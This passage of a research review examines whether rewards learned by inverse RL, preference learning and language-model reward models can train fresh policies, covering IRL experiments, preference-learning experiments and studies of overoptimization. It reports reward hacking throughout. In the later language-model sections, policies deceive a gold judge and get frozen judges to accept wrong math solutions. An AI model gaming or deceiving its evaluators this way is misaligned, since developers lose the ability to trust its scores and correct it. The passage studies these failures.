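PEMIRL's in-loop policy reached the destination on only 4.2% of voyages, less often than an agent moving at random. The fresh agent beat it with less training, 12,800 simulated voyages compared with 32,000. The difference is that the in-loop policy's reward kept changing. The final reward evidently contained enough information to guide a ship to its destination, but the in-loop policy had not learned to use that information.

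The linear reward, learned with maximum-entropy IRL, did worst of those tested, although that method had the best theoretical case for reuse. New agents trained on it reached their destinations on up to 38.5% of voyages partway through training, but this fell to 17.5% as they learned to exploit the reward by loitering in high-reward areas. This rise and fall follows the pattern of overoptimization.

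Loitering can earn more reward than arriving, because a voyage ends on arrival and the agent stops collecting the positive reward it gets at each step. Adding a constant to every step's reward can therefore change the best policy, which it could not do if all episodes had the same length. On Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, an episode normally ends when the robot falls, so the same bias would encourage the robot to stay upright. This may be part of the reason that maximum-entropy rewards worked for the robots but not for the voyages. It can't be the whole explanation, because GAIL's reward is never negative either, and new agents trained on it usually arrived.

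### What arriving does not measure

The true reward for a ship's captain is unknown, so the arrival rate is only a stand-in for it. The fresh agents trained on the simplified AIRL and PEMIRL rewards arrived by less direct routes than the real ships.

The researchers also used a planner to compute complete routes from the rewards, without training an agent. With the simplified AIRL and PEMIRL rewards, these routes were 12 to 14 times as long as the real ones. With the linear reward, they were 0.77 times as long and stayed much closer to the real routes. Under the same planning method, the largest gap between a planned route and the real one was typically 46 kilometers for the linear reward and 947 kilometers for simplified AIRL. A reward that gets a PPO agent to its destination can therefore still produce absurd behavior under a different optimizer. One plausible reason is that the planner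 finds long, high-scoring detours that PPO doesn't discover in 200 rounds of training.

Among the methods that learned a reward, the original PEMIRL code best predicted what real ships would do next, but training new agents on its frozen reward was unreliable. With one seed, the new agent arrived on 9.3% of voyages, about as often as with random moves. Adding a shaping term based on a value function raised the average arrival rate over the three seeds from 35% to 43%. The researchers conclude that the reward contains a usable signal on a poor scale, and its outputs had drifted into the thousands. Some of this failure therefore comes from difficulty optimizing the reward, not from exploitation.

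### Can a discriminator be reused?

The Arctic results contradict the general claim that a discriminator's reward can't train a new policy. GAIL's reward did train one for most voyages, and the simplified AIRL and PEMIRL rewards are also ordinary discriminator outputs.

They don't contradict the argument behind the claim, which is that a discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere once the policy matches the expert. PEMIRL's policy was far from matching the expert, so its discriminator could still tell real voyages from the policy's. A new agent needs to learn that same difference, between a ship heading for port and one wandering. The researchers give no in-loop arrival rate for GAIL or simplified AIRL, so we can't tell whether the same explanation holds for them. If it does, a discriminator is most reusable when its own policy has failed, and a developer may get a better reward by stopping a successful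 run early than by letting it converge.

Regularization may also have helped. The researchers penalized steep gradients in the simplified AIRL discriminator, which discourages abrupt changes in its scores. A smooth function of distance and bearing to the destination is likely to give reasonable scores even in cells that no ship in the data visited.

The Arctic test also did not change the environment's dynamics. The ships and voyages were not in the reward's training data, but each action moved a ship in the same way as before. An expert's reward is supposed to be most valuable when the dynamics change.

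### A robot with two disabled legs

In 2017, Fu and colleagues tested whether a learned reward could train a new policy in a changed body. They learned a reward from demonstrations of a simulated four-legged ant running forward, then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the frozen reward. The old gait fails on the new body, so a reward that only encodes the old policy can't pass this test.

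Agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward earned an average true return of 130.3, about 41% of the 315.5 that the same RL algorithm earned with the true reward. The ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the healthy ant had run sideways. In 2020, Ni and colleagues obtained 145.5 with maximum-entropy IRL and 141.1 with f-IRL, but they could not reproduce the AIRL result and quoted the original figure.

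GAIL's score of −58.8 in this test comes from running its old policy on the disabled ant, not from training a new policy on its discriminator. The score shows that a copied gait fails when the ant loses two legs, but it is not evidence about frozen discriminators. Ni and colleagues give −29.9 for GAIL, which is its score on Fu and colleagues' maze task.

State-only rewards did well here and in Fu and colleagues' small random environments. When they changed the transition probabilities in those environments, the state-only reward still led to optimal behavior, while a reward that also depended on the action led to behavior only slightly better than random choice. During the original training on HalfCheetah, however, AIRL's in-loop policy scored lower with a state-only reward (892) than with an unrestricted one (1,840). A developer who chose between the two by in-loop performance would pick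 the reward that is less likely to transfer.

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected to state-only rewards because locomotion tasks usually include a penalty for large movements, which depends on the action. Their algorithm lets the reward depend on both state and action. It replaces AIRL's freely learned shaping potential with empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence its next state. They tested the resulting rewards on a crippled ant and a rearranged maze, and reported better results than earlier IRL methods. A developer whose true reward depends on actions needs some way other than a state-only restriction to separate the reward from its shaping.

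### When a reward provably transfers

Demonstrations in more than one environment provide such a way. Each environment has its own shaping changes, which are changes to the reward that demonstrations there can't reveal. If the same expert also acts under different dynamics, only the changes that are invisible in both environments remain possible. Earlier theory had shown that two suitable environments can determine the reward up to an added constant if the learner knows the expert's policy exactly.

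Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2024 that this condition can fail badly when the learner has only a sample of behavior. Their example has two states, and the expert wants to be in the second. In one environment, chance alone decides the next state. In another, one action slightly changes the odds in one of the states. These two environments satisfy the condition however small that change is. But the expert has almost no influence in either, so it acts almost at random, and a reward with its sign reversed explains its behavior nearly as well as the true one. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in the second state, a policy trained on the reversed reward tends to leave it.

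Their own condition therefore measures how different the two environments are:

ε = ε̂ / ( η · σ · sin²(θ/2) )

Here ε̂ bounds how far either expert falls short of the best possible score under the learned reward, and ε bounds the loss in true reward when a new policy trains on that reward under any dynamics. θ is the angle between the two environments' sets of invisible changes, ignoring the constant that every environment leaves undetermined. The constants η and σ depend on the entropy bonus and the problem. If θ falls from 60 degrees to 6, the bound on the loss becomes about 90 times as large.

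For a reward learned from one expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour could guarantee transfer only to environments similar to the original. Part of the bound in this guarantee depends on how much the environments differ, and that part does not shrink with more demonstrations. Both guarantees assume that the expert's behavior is partly random, as in maximum-entropy IRL, and that every policy sometimes visits every state.

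The two-expert guarantee is also very loose. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound contains the factor exp(2RH/τ), where R is the largest possible reward, H is the effective length of an episode, and τ is the weight of the bonus. Even when R and τ are 1 and H is ten steps, this factor is almost 500 million. The theorem is mainly useful for deciding which demonstrations to collect. In a small simulated grid where the two experts faced wind from different directions, stronger wind made the angle larger, and rewards did transfer better.

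Villin and colleagues turned this advice into an algorithm in November 2026. Their learner has a fixed set of environments and chooses where the expert should demonstrate next. It first cycles through all of them to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment whose demonstrations would add the most new information about the reward. They proved that the worst loss over the set then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are in the set. An environment outside the set has a further loss if its best policy depends on some aspect of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, and more demonstrations can't remove that loss.

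Tests of the method used sets of 100 small mazes, about a third of which had no route to any goal. Without the initial cycle, the learner needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as it did with 100 when it visited the mazes in turn. It often chose unsolvable mazes. An expert that can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are worth the same. A successful run to the goal shows this less clearly.

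The same work includes a test of GAIL that retrains policies under changed dynamics. Villin and colleagues learned rewards from 100 demonstrations in small random environments, optimized a new policy on each reward in 1,000 unseen environments, and recorded the worst loss in true return. When the training environments varied widely, the loss was 0.96 for GAIL's reward, 0.24 for ordinary IRL in a single environment, and 0.13 for IRL with actively chosen environments. A policy that copied the expert without using a reward lost 0.20, less than either reward learned in a single environment, which is some evidence against the idea that a reward transfers better than a policy. In a separate comparison, where the training environments were all equivalent for the purpose of transfer, every method, including GAIL, performed similarly on those environments. The environments had 20 states and linear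 rewards, so the numbers may not carry over to neural networks. They are consistent with the Arctic result, in which discriminator rewards worked for new agents as long as the dynamics stayed the same.

### Why the gap runs in both directions

An in-loop score depends on both the reward and how well the policy adapted as that reward changed. A fresh policy trains on a fixed reward, so it can do better if adapting to the changes was the main difficulty, as seems to have been the case for PEMIRL. It does worse if the reward lacks something that the in-loop policy learned earlier or from the original dynamics. Both effects can occur in one run, and in-loop performance alone can't show which is larger.

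The choice of algorithm also doesn't determine whether a learned reward works for new policies. Maximum-entropy IRL produced some of the most reusable rewards on the simulated robots and the least reusable one in the Arctic, where its reward was linear and each episode ended on success. AIRL's reward was useless in one group's reimplementation and the best of those tested at sea. The IRL evidence therefore supports the claim that co-adapted rewards sometimes fail on new policies, but not that they generally do. Whether they fail depends on the form of the reward, how far the in-loop policy got, and whether the dynamics change. A fresh policy sometimes does much better than the one that helped to fit its reward.

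## New policies trained on rewards learned from preferences in games and simulated robots

Rewards learned from preferences, unlike discriminators, need not flatten out as the policy improves, but policies trained on them have still failed, sometimes badly. In most of the experiments, a program rather than a person compared the clips, using the game score or the simulator's own reward, so careless raters and vague instructions can't explain those failures.

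### Pong with no new comparisons

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues ran the forerunner of these tests, a variant of their method in which they collected comparisons only at the start of training. They used 5,500 simulated labels for each Atari run and 700 for each robot run. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves.

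Their explanation is that an agent's behavior shifts during training, so a reward fitted to its early behavior captures only part of the true reward. This fits Pong well, because an agent early in training loses nearly every point. Most of the informative comparisons would be between clips in which it concedes a point and clips in which it doesn't, and very few would show it winning one.

This result shows that a reward fitted to a policy's early play can fail once the policy improves. It was not a retraining test, because the policy that supplied the early clips also trained on the reward. Retraining tests mostly measure whether a reward fitted while one policy improved can still train a new policy from scratch.

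### Frozen rewards in nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues ran that test in 2018. In their original runs, the policy first learned to imitate human demonstrations. A simulated labeler then compared 500 pairs of 1.7-second clips before the main training and 6,300 more pairs during it. After 50 million steps of play, the researchers froze the learned reward from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it for another 50 million steps.

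The new agents did much worse than the original ones in three games: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The learned reward rose dramatically in all three while the game score collapsed, so the agents were exploiting the reward.

Ibarz and colleagues added these three games to six that are more commonly used because the three are hard to explore. Points are also rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. No points are scored in most clips, so the labeler often has no preference between two clips and the network learns little from the pair.

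Another weakness is that a label shows which clip deserved more reward, but not at which moment. Ibarz and colleagues found that learned and true reward agreed better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and they attribute some of the exploitation to this coarse timing. For example, if a network gives some reward for approaching a key as well as for picking it up, an agent might approach the key repeatedly without ever taking it.

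They concluded that training the reward and the policy together is not a problem in itself, because a reward fixed after training never gave significantly better results than one that kept changing. The comparison slightly favored the fixed rewards, since each came from the best run, while the original scores were averages over three runs. A changing reward evidently did not hurt the policies trained alongside it in Atari, though it seems to have hurt PEMIRL's policy in the Arctic.

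They also concluded that live feedback closes loopholes. Once the policy uses an exploit often, it appears in the clips, the labeler marks it down, and it no longer earns a high reward after the next update. With live feedback, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops in the game score while the learned reward rose, mostly when the labels were noisy. This supports live feedback as a way to train the in-loop policy. It is less reassuring about the learned reward, because a loophole that this policy never finds gets no labels and remains when someone freezes the reward.

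### Looking inside a learned reward

One way to find loopholes before training a policy is to check which parts of the input affect the learned reward. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, did this with saliency maps, which show how much altering each part of the input changes the output. They trained their networks to predict the true reward of each step of an expert's play instead of using preferences, which should make it easier to learn the reward accurately.

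In a small gridworld, the agent earns 1 point when it covers a goal block. The learned reward matched the true one on the expert's moves, but a saliency map suggested that the learned reward was 1 whenever no goal block was visible. The researchers confirmed this with made-up images. The output was close to 1 when they deleted the block, although the agent had reached nothing, and close to 0 when they added a second block, although the agent had just covered the first.

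Michaud and colleagues trained new agents on this reward in a world with two goal blocks. Although the reward looks likely to mislead a new policy, the agents' true returns were almost identical to those of agents trained on the true reward. The learned reward's outputs in that world were wrong, but they were still slightly higher at a goal than elsewhere, which was enough to train the agents well. The same reward would fail completely in another world the researchers describe, where an object removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it.

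They found something similar in the Atari game Seaquest, where the learned reward depended mostly on the score display. With the display visible, a new agent trained on that reward earned 712 points, compared with 1,746 for an agent trained on the true reward. Even with the display hidden, the new agent earned 540 points, compared with 934. In Breakout, the learned reward depended on the position of the ball, a much more sensible basis, but the new agent still earned only 142 points, compared with 360.

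Saliency maps are therefore useful for showing what a reward depends on, but they don't predict whether it can train a policy. A large change in a reward's output, such as multiplying every value by ten, may leave the best policy unchanged, while a tiny change that swaps the best and second-best outcomes can ruin the policy.

### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

Another check, testing how well the reward predicts preferences it was not trained on, can reveal little about the reward, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

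The researchers used three simulated robot tasks: touching a target with a robot arm (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They trained an expert on each task's true reward, then degraded it by replacing from none to all of its actions with random ones. This gave them 324 episodes, ranging from expert to very poor. For each of the 52,326 possible pairs, they labeled which episode had the higher true reward. They then fitted a reward network to the labels and trained new policies on the learned reward for a million steps.

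| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Learned reward of the policy trained on it | Learned reward of the policy trained on the true reward | Success rates of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10% and 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60% and 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1% and 97% |

In every task, the learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one. In other experiments, higher accuracy did not reliably help. Some rewards with over 99% accuracy on new comparisons still produced bad policies, and rewards with 99.5% accuracy on validation data did worse than rewards trained on less data that had 98.5% accuracy.

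The new policy folded up the Reacher arm and spun it very fast. In the training data, high speed went along with slightly higher reward, so the reward network gave speed a small positive weight. No policy in the data spun the arm nearly that fast, and at extreme speeds even a small weight gives more reward than touching the target. In the feeding task, the spoon in the training data nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward movement in that direction, so the new policy carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

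This can happen despite high test accuracy because the test comparisons came from the same degraded expert as the training comparisons. Reinforcement learning optimizes for the highest score, and it produced behavior that neither set contained.

Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved results on Reacher. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input there, the distance to the mouth, is necessary for the reward. For itch scratching, the only remedy that worked was adding an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully, which amounts to giving the network the hard part of what it had to learn.

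They also penalized the policy for moving away from the training data, which made things worse. They estimated the distance with a discriminator that they trained beforehand and never updated, so the policy had a second network to exploit. The KL penalty in RLHF doesn't have this weakness, because developers can compute it from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the text.

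Live feedback also failed in a preliminary experiment by Tien and colleagues. They collected new comparisons on the latest policy's behavior and refitted the reward 50 times. The reward stayed accurate on test comparisons, but the policies still performed poorly. Live feedback therefore does not always work as it did for Ibarz and colleagues in Atari.

The main experiments used data from a degraded expert and finished fitting the reward before any policy trained on it, so there was no in-loop policy. Policies can therefore exploit a learned reward without co-adaptation, and a failed retraining test doesn't by itself show that co-adaptation caused the failure. Showing that requires an experiment that changes only how the in-loop policy trains.

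### More training for one policy, worse results for the next

McKinney and colleagues did this in 2023 with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward and loses a little reward for large movements. Each reward-learning run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread over 50 rounds. They varied only how long the in-loop policy trained between rounds, from 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round, or one million to eight million steps in total.

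For each amount of training between rounds, reward learning was run ten times. Each of the ten resulting rewards was then frozen and used to train five fresh policies from random weights, with the same RL algorithm as the in-loop policy. More training between rounds made the in-loop policies better and the fresh policies worse. Choosing the amount of training by how well the in-loop policy performs, as is usual, would therefore select the rewards that were worst for training fresh policies.

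HalfCheetah should have been an easy case because its true reward is simple, and it was the partial exception in Tien and colleagues' work. With 780 comparisons, the new policy badly exploited the learned reward. With 7,140, the learned reward scored the new policy and the expert about equally, and with 52,326 it correctly scored the expert far higher (816, against 191 for the new policy). The new policy still ran poorly in that last case, but given its low learned reward, this was a failure to optimize, and the reward looked sound.

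McKinney and colleagues suspect that too much of the data came from good behavior. They compared clips from one run at each extreme and found that those from the run with one million training steps covered the whole range of true reward, while those from the run with eight million were concentrated near the top. A robot that trains for 160,000 steps between rounds may be running well after the first few rounds, so most of the 2,000 comparisons are between one good stride and another. The reward network fits those fine distinctions but has little data on how flailing differs from a clumsy run, and a policy starting from random weights first needs a reward that reflects that difference.

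This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers could have tested it by, for example, adding comparisons of bad behavior to the eight-million-step data and checking whether the fresh policies recovered, but they didn't. Tien and colleagues' result gives the idea some indirect support, since their comparisons ranged from random flailing to expert running and produced a reasonable HalfCheetah reward. However, they also had several times as many comparisons. Michaud and colleagues' result is some evidence against the idea, since they fitted their Atari rewards to expert play alone, and new agents still reached about 40% of the returns that the true reward produced with the score displayed. But they had the true reward for every step, which is far more information than a preference.

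It is also unclear whether the fresh HalfCheetah policies were exploiting the learned reward, because McKinney and colleagues report only the policies' true returns. The learned reward might instead distinguish too poorly between bad behaviors to guide an untrained policy, in which case the policies would have scored low on it as well.

Crowding doesn't obviously explain the Atari failures either. Ibarz and colleagues asked for fewer labels as training went on, and by their formula about half of the 6,300 labels came in the first 12 million of the 50 million steps. But their policies had already learned from human demonstrations when the first clips were made, so even the early data contained little truly random play. McKinney and colleagues say they don't know whether the two failures have the same cause.

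### Spurious peaks and ensembles

The clearest example of a loophole comes from McKinney and colleagues' gridworld. A wall with a narrow gap divides the 20-by-20 grid into two rooms, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The researchers fitted a reward to 2,500 comparisons, froze it, and directly computed the policy that maximizes it plus a small bonus for randomness. This method can't get stuck on a worse policy, so any failure must come from the learned reward.

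The in-loop policies mostly stayed inside, so the data included little about the outside room, and the reward networks sometimes gave cells there a higher reward than any cell inside. A fresh policy trained on such a reward went outside and earned almost no true reward. Some fresh policies did substantially better than the in-loop policy that had helped fit their reward, but almost as many did substantially worse.

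The researchers then replaced each network with an ensemble of five, trained on different resamplings of the comparisons, and used their average output as the reward. Every fresh policy now did at least as well as its in-loop policy. The five networks give similar outputs where they have data, but elsewhere their errors differ and partly cancel. If the errors were independent, averaging would shrink their typical size by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Smaller errors matter because an optimizer seeks the highest predicted reward, so a single large overestimate is enough to ruin the policy.

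The ensemble made almost no difference to the in-loop policies, which helps explain why researchers might not use one. Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three networks, mainly to choose which clips to compare. Ibarz and colleagues dropped it because it didn't choose better clips than random selection and slowed training. All of their frozen rewards were therefore single networks, and nobody knows whether an ensemble would have prevented the agents' failures in Hero or Private Eye. McKinney and colleagues tested ensembles only in the gridworld. An ensemble also can't remove an error that all its members share, such as the weight on speed in Reacher, because each network would learn it from the same data.

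### When a worse reward does no harm

The result was different in a smaller gridworld, a 10 by 10 grid where the agent earned 10 points for getting from the lower left corner to the lower right. Training the in-loop policy for longer did not hurt the fresh policies, even though the learned reward was getting worse by one common measure. The fresh policies did slightly better than the in-loop ones throughout.

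The EPIC distance compares two reward functions without training a policy. It adjusts both rewards to remove the effect of potential-based shaping, puts them on the same scale, and then measures how far apart they are over a chosen set of moves. In a small gridworld, the distance between the learned and true rewards began to grow after 400,000 steps of in-loop training.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that a gradual decline is unlikely in a small gridworld. Either the in-loop policy finds the best behavior for the current reward in every round, and so does a fresh policy, or the in-loop policy explores too little and reward learning fails altogether. The reward also only needs to draw a policy to one corner, which it can still do after becoming quite inaccurate elsewhere.

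EPIC distance also depends a good deal on which moves it is measured on. Tien and colleagues compared a small reward network with a larger one. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the data used to fit the rewards (0.210, against 0.233 for the small one), but further from it on the behavior of the policies trained on those rewards (0.707 against 0.598). Someone who measured EPIC distance only on the fitting data would choose the wrong network, for much the same reason as someone who relied on test accuracy.

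### Tests since 2025

Few researchers have followed up on McKinney and colleagues' call for more retraining tests. In control and robotics, only one direct test of a reward learned from preferences seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Training time is not the obstacle, at least in simulation, since training an agent on a learned reward for a million steps in MuJoCo took about an hour in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025).

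A more likely reason is that many researchers now finish training the reward before they train any policy on it. *PrefMoE* (2026) fits its reward to a fixed set of human preferences, and *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) trains a vision-language model on robot failures and keeps it frozen during RL. Such work has no policy trained alongside the reward to compare a new one with. The frozen reward can still have loopholes, and *CriticHack* (2026) studies robot policies optimized against a frozen reward.

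Two related experiments from 2026 are informative, though neither is quite a retraining test of this kind. *iARCS* (2026) studies 3D scene generation with rewards written as computer programs, which the system revises after inspecting failures. Training on the final reward from the start scored 69.1, 61.8 and 32.2 on three tasks, compared with 73.8, 66.0 and 33.4 for the full process with its changing rewards. Training on the initial reward alone scored 28.4, 22.7 and 9.6. Nearly all the benefit of revising the reward therefore came from the final version, and the small remaining gaps are about the size of the variation between runs. Readable programs may be less prone to spurious peaks than neural networks, so this result may not carry over to neural reward models.

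The other experiment suggests that live feedback helps only if the labels are still right once the policy starts hacking the reward. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), the reward model learns from a reward signal that the agent can hack. The researchers froze the model after an initial phase and let the same policy keep training on it. This worked where the model already captured the true reward, but in one gridworld where it didn't, the policy started hacking the reward. Updating the model without an extra safeguard would have been no better, because the model would have learned to reward the hack.

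The direct test is by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They start with a flawed reward that a person has written by hand and learn a correction to it:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_hand(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here r_hand is the hand-written reward and g is a neural network. In one task, r_hand rewards a fleet of self-driving cars for the average speed on a highway, and the cars learn to block the on-ramp so other cars can't merge. In each round, the researchers train a policy on the current reward, a simulated labeler compares its behavior with that of a fixed reference policy, and the researchers refit g to all the comparisons so far. Penalties keep g close to zero where r_hand already agrees with the labels. Where r_hand disagrees with them, the penalties push g toward lowering the reward for the worse behavior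 and leaving the reward for the better behavior unchanged.

The researchers then froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies from scratch in three tasks: traffic control, insulin dosing for diabetes and pandemic policy. With three random seeds per task, the new policies came close to the best achievable performance in all three tasks and did not show the failure that McKinney and colleagues had found.

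There are several possible reasons. The hand-written part of the reward doesn't depend on any policy, so a fresh policy gets some sensible guidance even in situations that nobody compared. A correction that mostly subtracts reward is also less likely to create new peaks in the reward. Every comparison included the reference policy, so the data could not consist only of the latest policy's good behavior. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not run the same test on rewards that other methods learned from scratch, so we can't tell which reasons matter, or whether those rewards would have passed too.

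They also trained the new policies for longer than the policies in the repair loop. Performance held steady or improved in traffic control and pandemic policy but eventually deteriorated in insulin dosing, much as language models do when developers overoptimize a reward model. They advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as the policies used to repair the reward. This is sensible if the new policy learns at about the same rate as the old ones, but a stronger algorithm or a larger network could reach the same bad behavior in fewer steps.

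## Overoptimization of reward models in language model training

Language models that keep training on a frozen reward model improve at first and then get worse, as the insulin-dosing policies did. Researchers have measured this decline in enough detail to fit formulas to it.

### A large model in place of human raters

Finding where the decline begins requires measuring true quality at many points during training. With human raters, this takes a large number of judgments, because the differences are often small. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a gold reward model, a six-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project whose scores they treated as true quality.

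The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of the pairs for validation and fitted smaller reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, to the rest. They froze each small model, optimized a language model against it using PPO or best-of-n selection, and scored the language model's answers with both reward models. As optimization continued, the small model's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose at first and then fell.

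One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a reward model with 12 million parameters gave its highest score to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it gave its highest score to a description of a tornado, which it scored far above the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but which had a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, the highest-scoring answer was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are much noisier than the average over many, and the gold model's scores for riddles are not very reliable.

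This design measures how far the small model departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from human judgment, which can matter a great deal. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), some policies learned to earn high scores from a 120-billion-parameter gold model by deceiving it.

### Two curves and their peaks

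Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change to the policy, so d grows in proportion to the change. Gao and colleagues found that the following formula fits the gold scores under best-of-n selection:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

For RL, the formula is:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in average gold score over the starting policy, with gold scores scaled to a variance of 1. In the first formula, α is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and β sets how quickly further distance reduces that gain. α and β play similar roles in the second formula but have different values. Both coefficients depend on the reward model's size and data. This β is not the KL coefficient from the training objective, although the field uses the same letter for both.

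The best-of-n curve is a parabola with slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The KL divergence of best-of-n depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses made-up values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.15.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
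|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.40 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

In this example, ten answers are enough for most of the gain, and going from 147 answers to 60,000 loses a third of it. The developer couldn't detect this loss from the learned reward's scores, because they keep rising as the number of answers increases.

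The RL curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls more gently afterward. It can't be right very close to the starting policy because its slope is infinite there, but the alternatives that Gao and colleagues tried fitted or extrapolated worse. The best-of-n formula has stronger support because they chose it after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

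RL uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. A KL limit in nats that works for best-of-n therefore can't be applied unchanged to a PPO run. The two methods look much more alike when gold score is plotted against learned reward, although RL reached a higher peak.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds the same rise and fall in true reward as n increases in best-of-n, and avoids the fall by subtracting a penalty from the scores of unusual answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four cases that are possible in theory for methods of this kind. True reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. It changes direction at most once in each case, so the best n is fairly easy to find for anyone who can measure the true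 reward.

### Larger reward models and more data

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models led to higher gold scores. In the RL formula, α stayed about the same as reward models grew, while β fell, so the main benefit of a larger model was that the gold score declined later and less.

Size still helps with current models but doesn't prevent the decline. Liu and colleagues trained language models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters as judges to grade answers. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, the larger ones led to higher peaks and delayed the decline. But by the end of training, every policy was exploiting its judge, and most had earned the highest possible score from it.

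Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models with judges that pick the better of two stories. A 4-billion-parameter policy did best with the largest judge they tried, which had 14 billion parameters. So it can be worth making a reward model larger than the policy it trains. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories poorly predicted how good a policy it would train. For example, one judge that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. Tien and colleagues had found the same problem with robots.

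More data also helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times only lowered the loss from 0.686 to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

### What a KL penalty does

A KL penalty is the standard protection against overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found that it did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It only made the policy stop sooner on the same curve of gold score against distance, much as ending the run early would. At a given distance, the penalty raised the learned reward but not the gold score, which made the learned reward more misleading. They ran their other RL experiments without a penalty and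 warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

In 2026, Liu and colleagues also found that adding a KL penalty did not prevent the decline. A penalty that is too strong blocks improvements as well as exploits. In one set of runs by Raychev and colleagues, reducing the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from about 380 to more than 1,100 on an Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players.

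These results make sense if the penalty controls only how far the policy moves. It adds no information about which answers are good. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is can use a penalty to stay cautious, but still has to guess how strong to make it.

### Does a stronger policy overoptimize more?

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between learned reward and gold score was almost the same for both, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster.

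This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. It covers only two policies, and the policies and reward models all belonged to the GPT-3 family, so the result may not hold for the mismatched base models that did badly in *RewardBench 2*. Gao and colleagues also expected their formulas to fail once models became capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) trained models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on school math problems, using frozen judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The models hardly improved at solving new problems, so there was no clear rise in true performance before a decline, but the judges accepted more and more wrong solutions.

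Wang measured this on a scale where 0 means that the judge accepts the same share of wrong solutions as before training, or less, and 1 means that it accepts all of them. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, both policies reached about 0.97. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy was less deceptive than the smaller one (0.65 against 0.82). With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family as the 1.5-billion-parameter one, the smaller policy reached 0.37 and the larger one 0.41. The quality of the judge mattered far more than the size of the policy, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding.

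Raychev and colleagues found a clearer effect of policy size, but only with some judges. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the gold rating peaked at about step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy and about step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter one. Two smaller policies were still near their best when the run ended, around step 460. When the judge gave its verdict directly, larger policies did better. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but the runs don't establish this. The results also don't directly contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who measured KL divergence rather than training steps, since a larger policy could peak at the same KL divergence in fewer steps.

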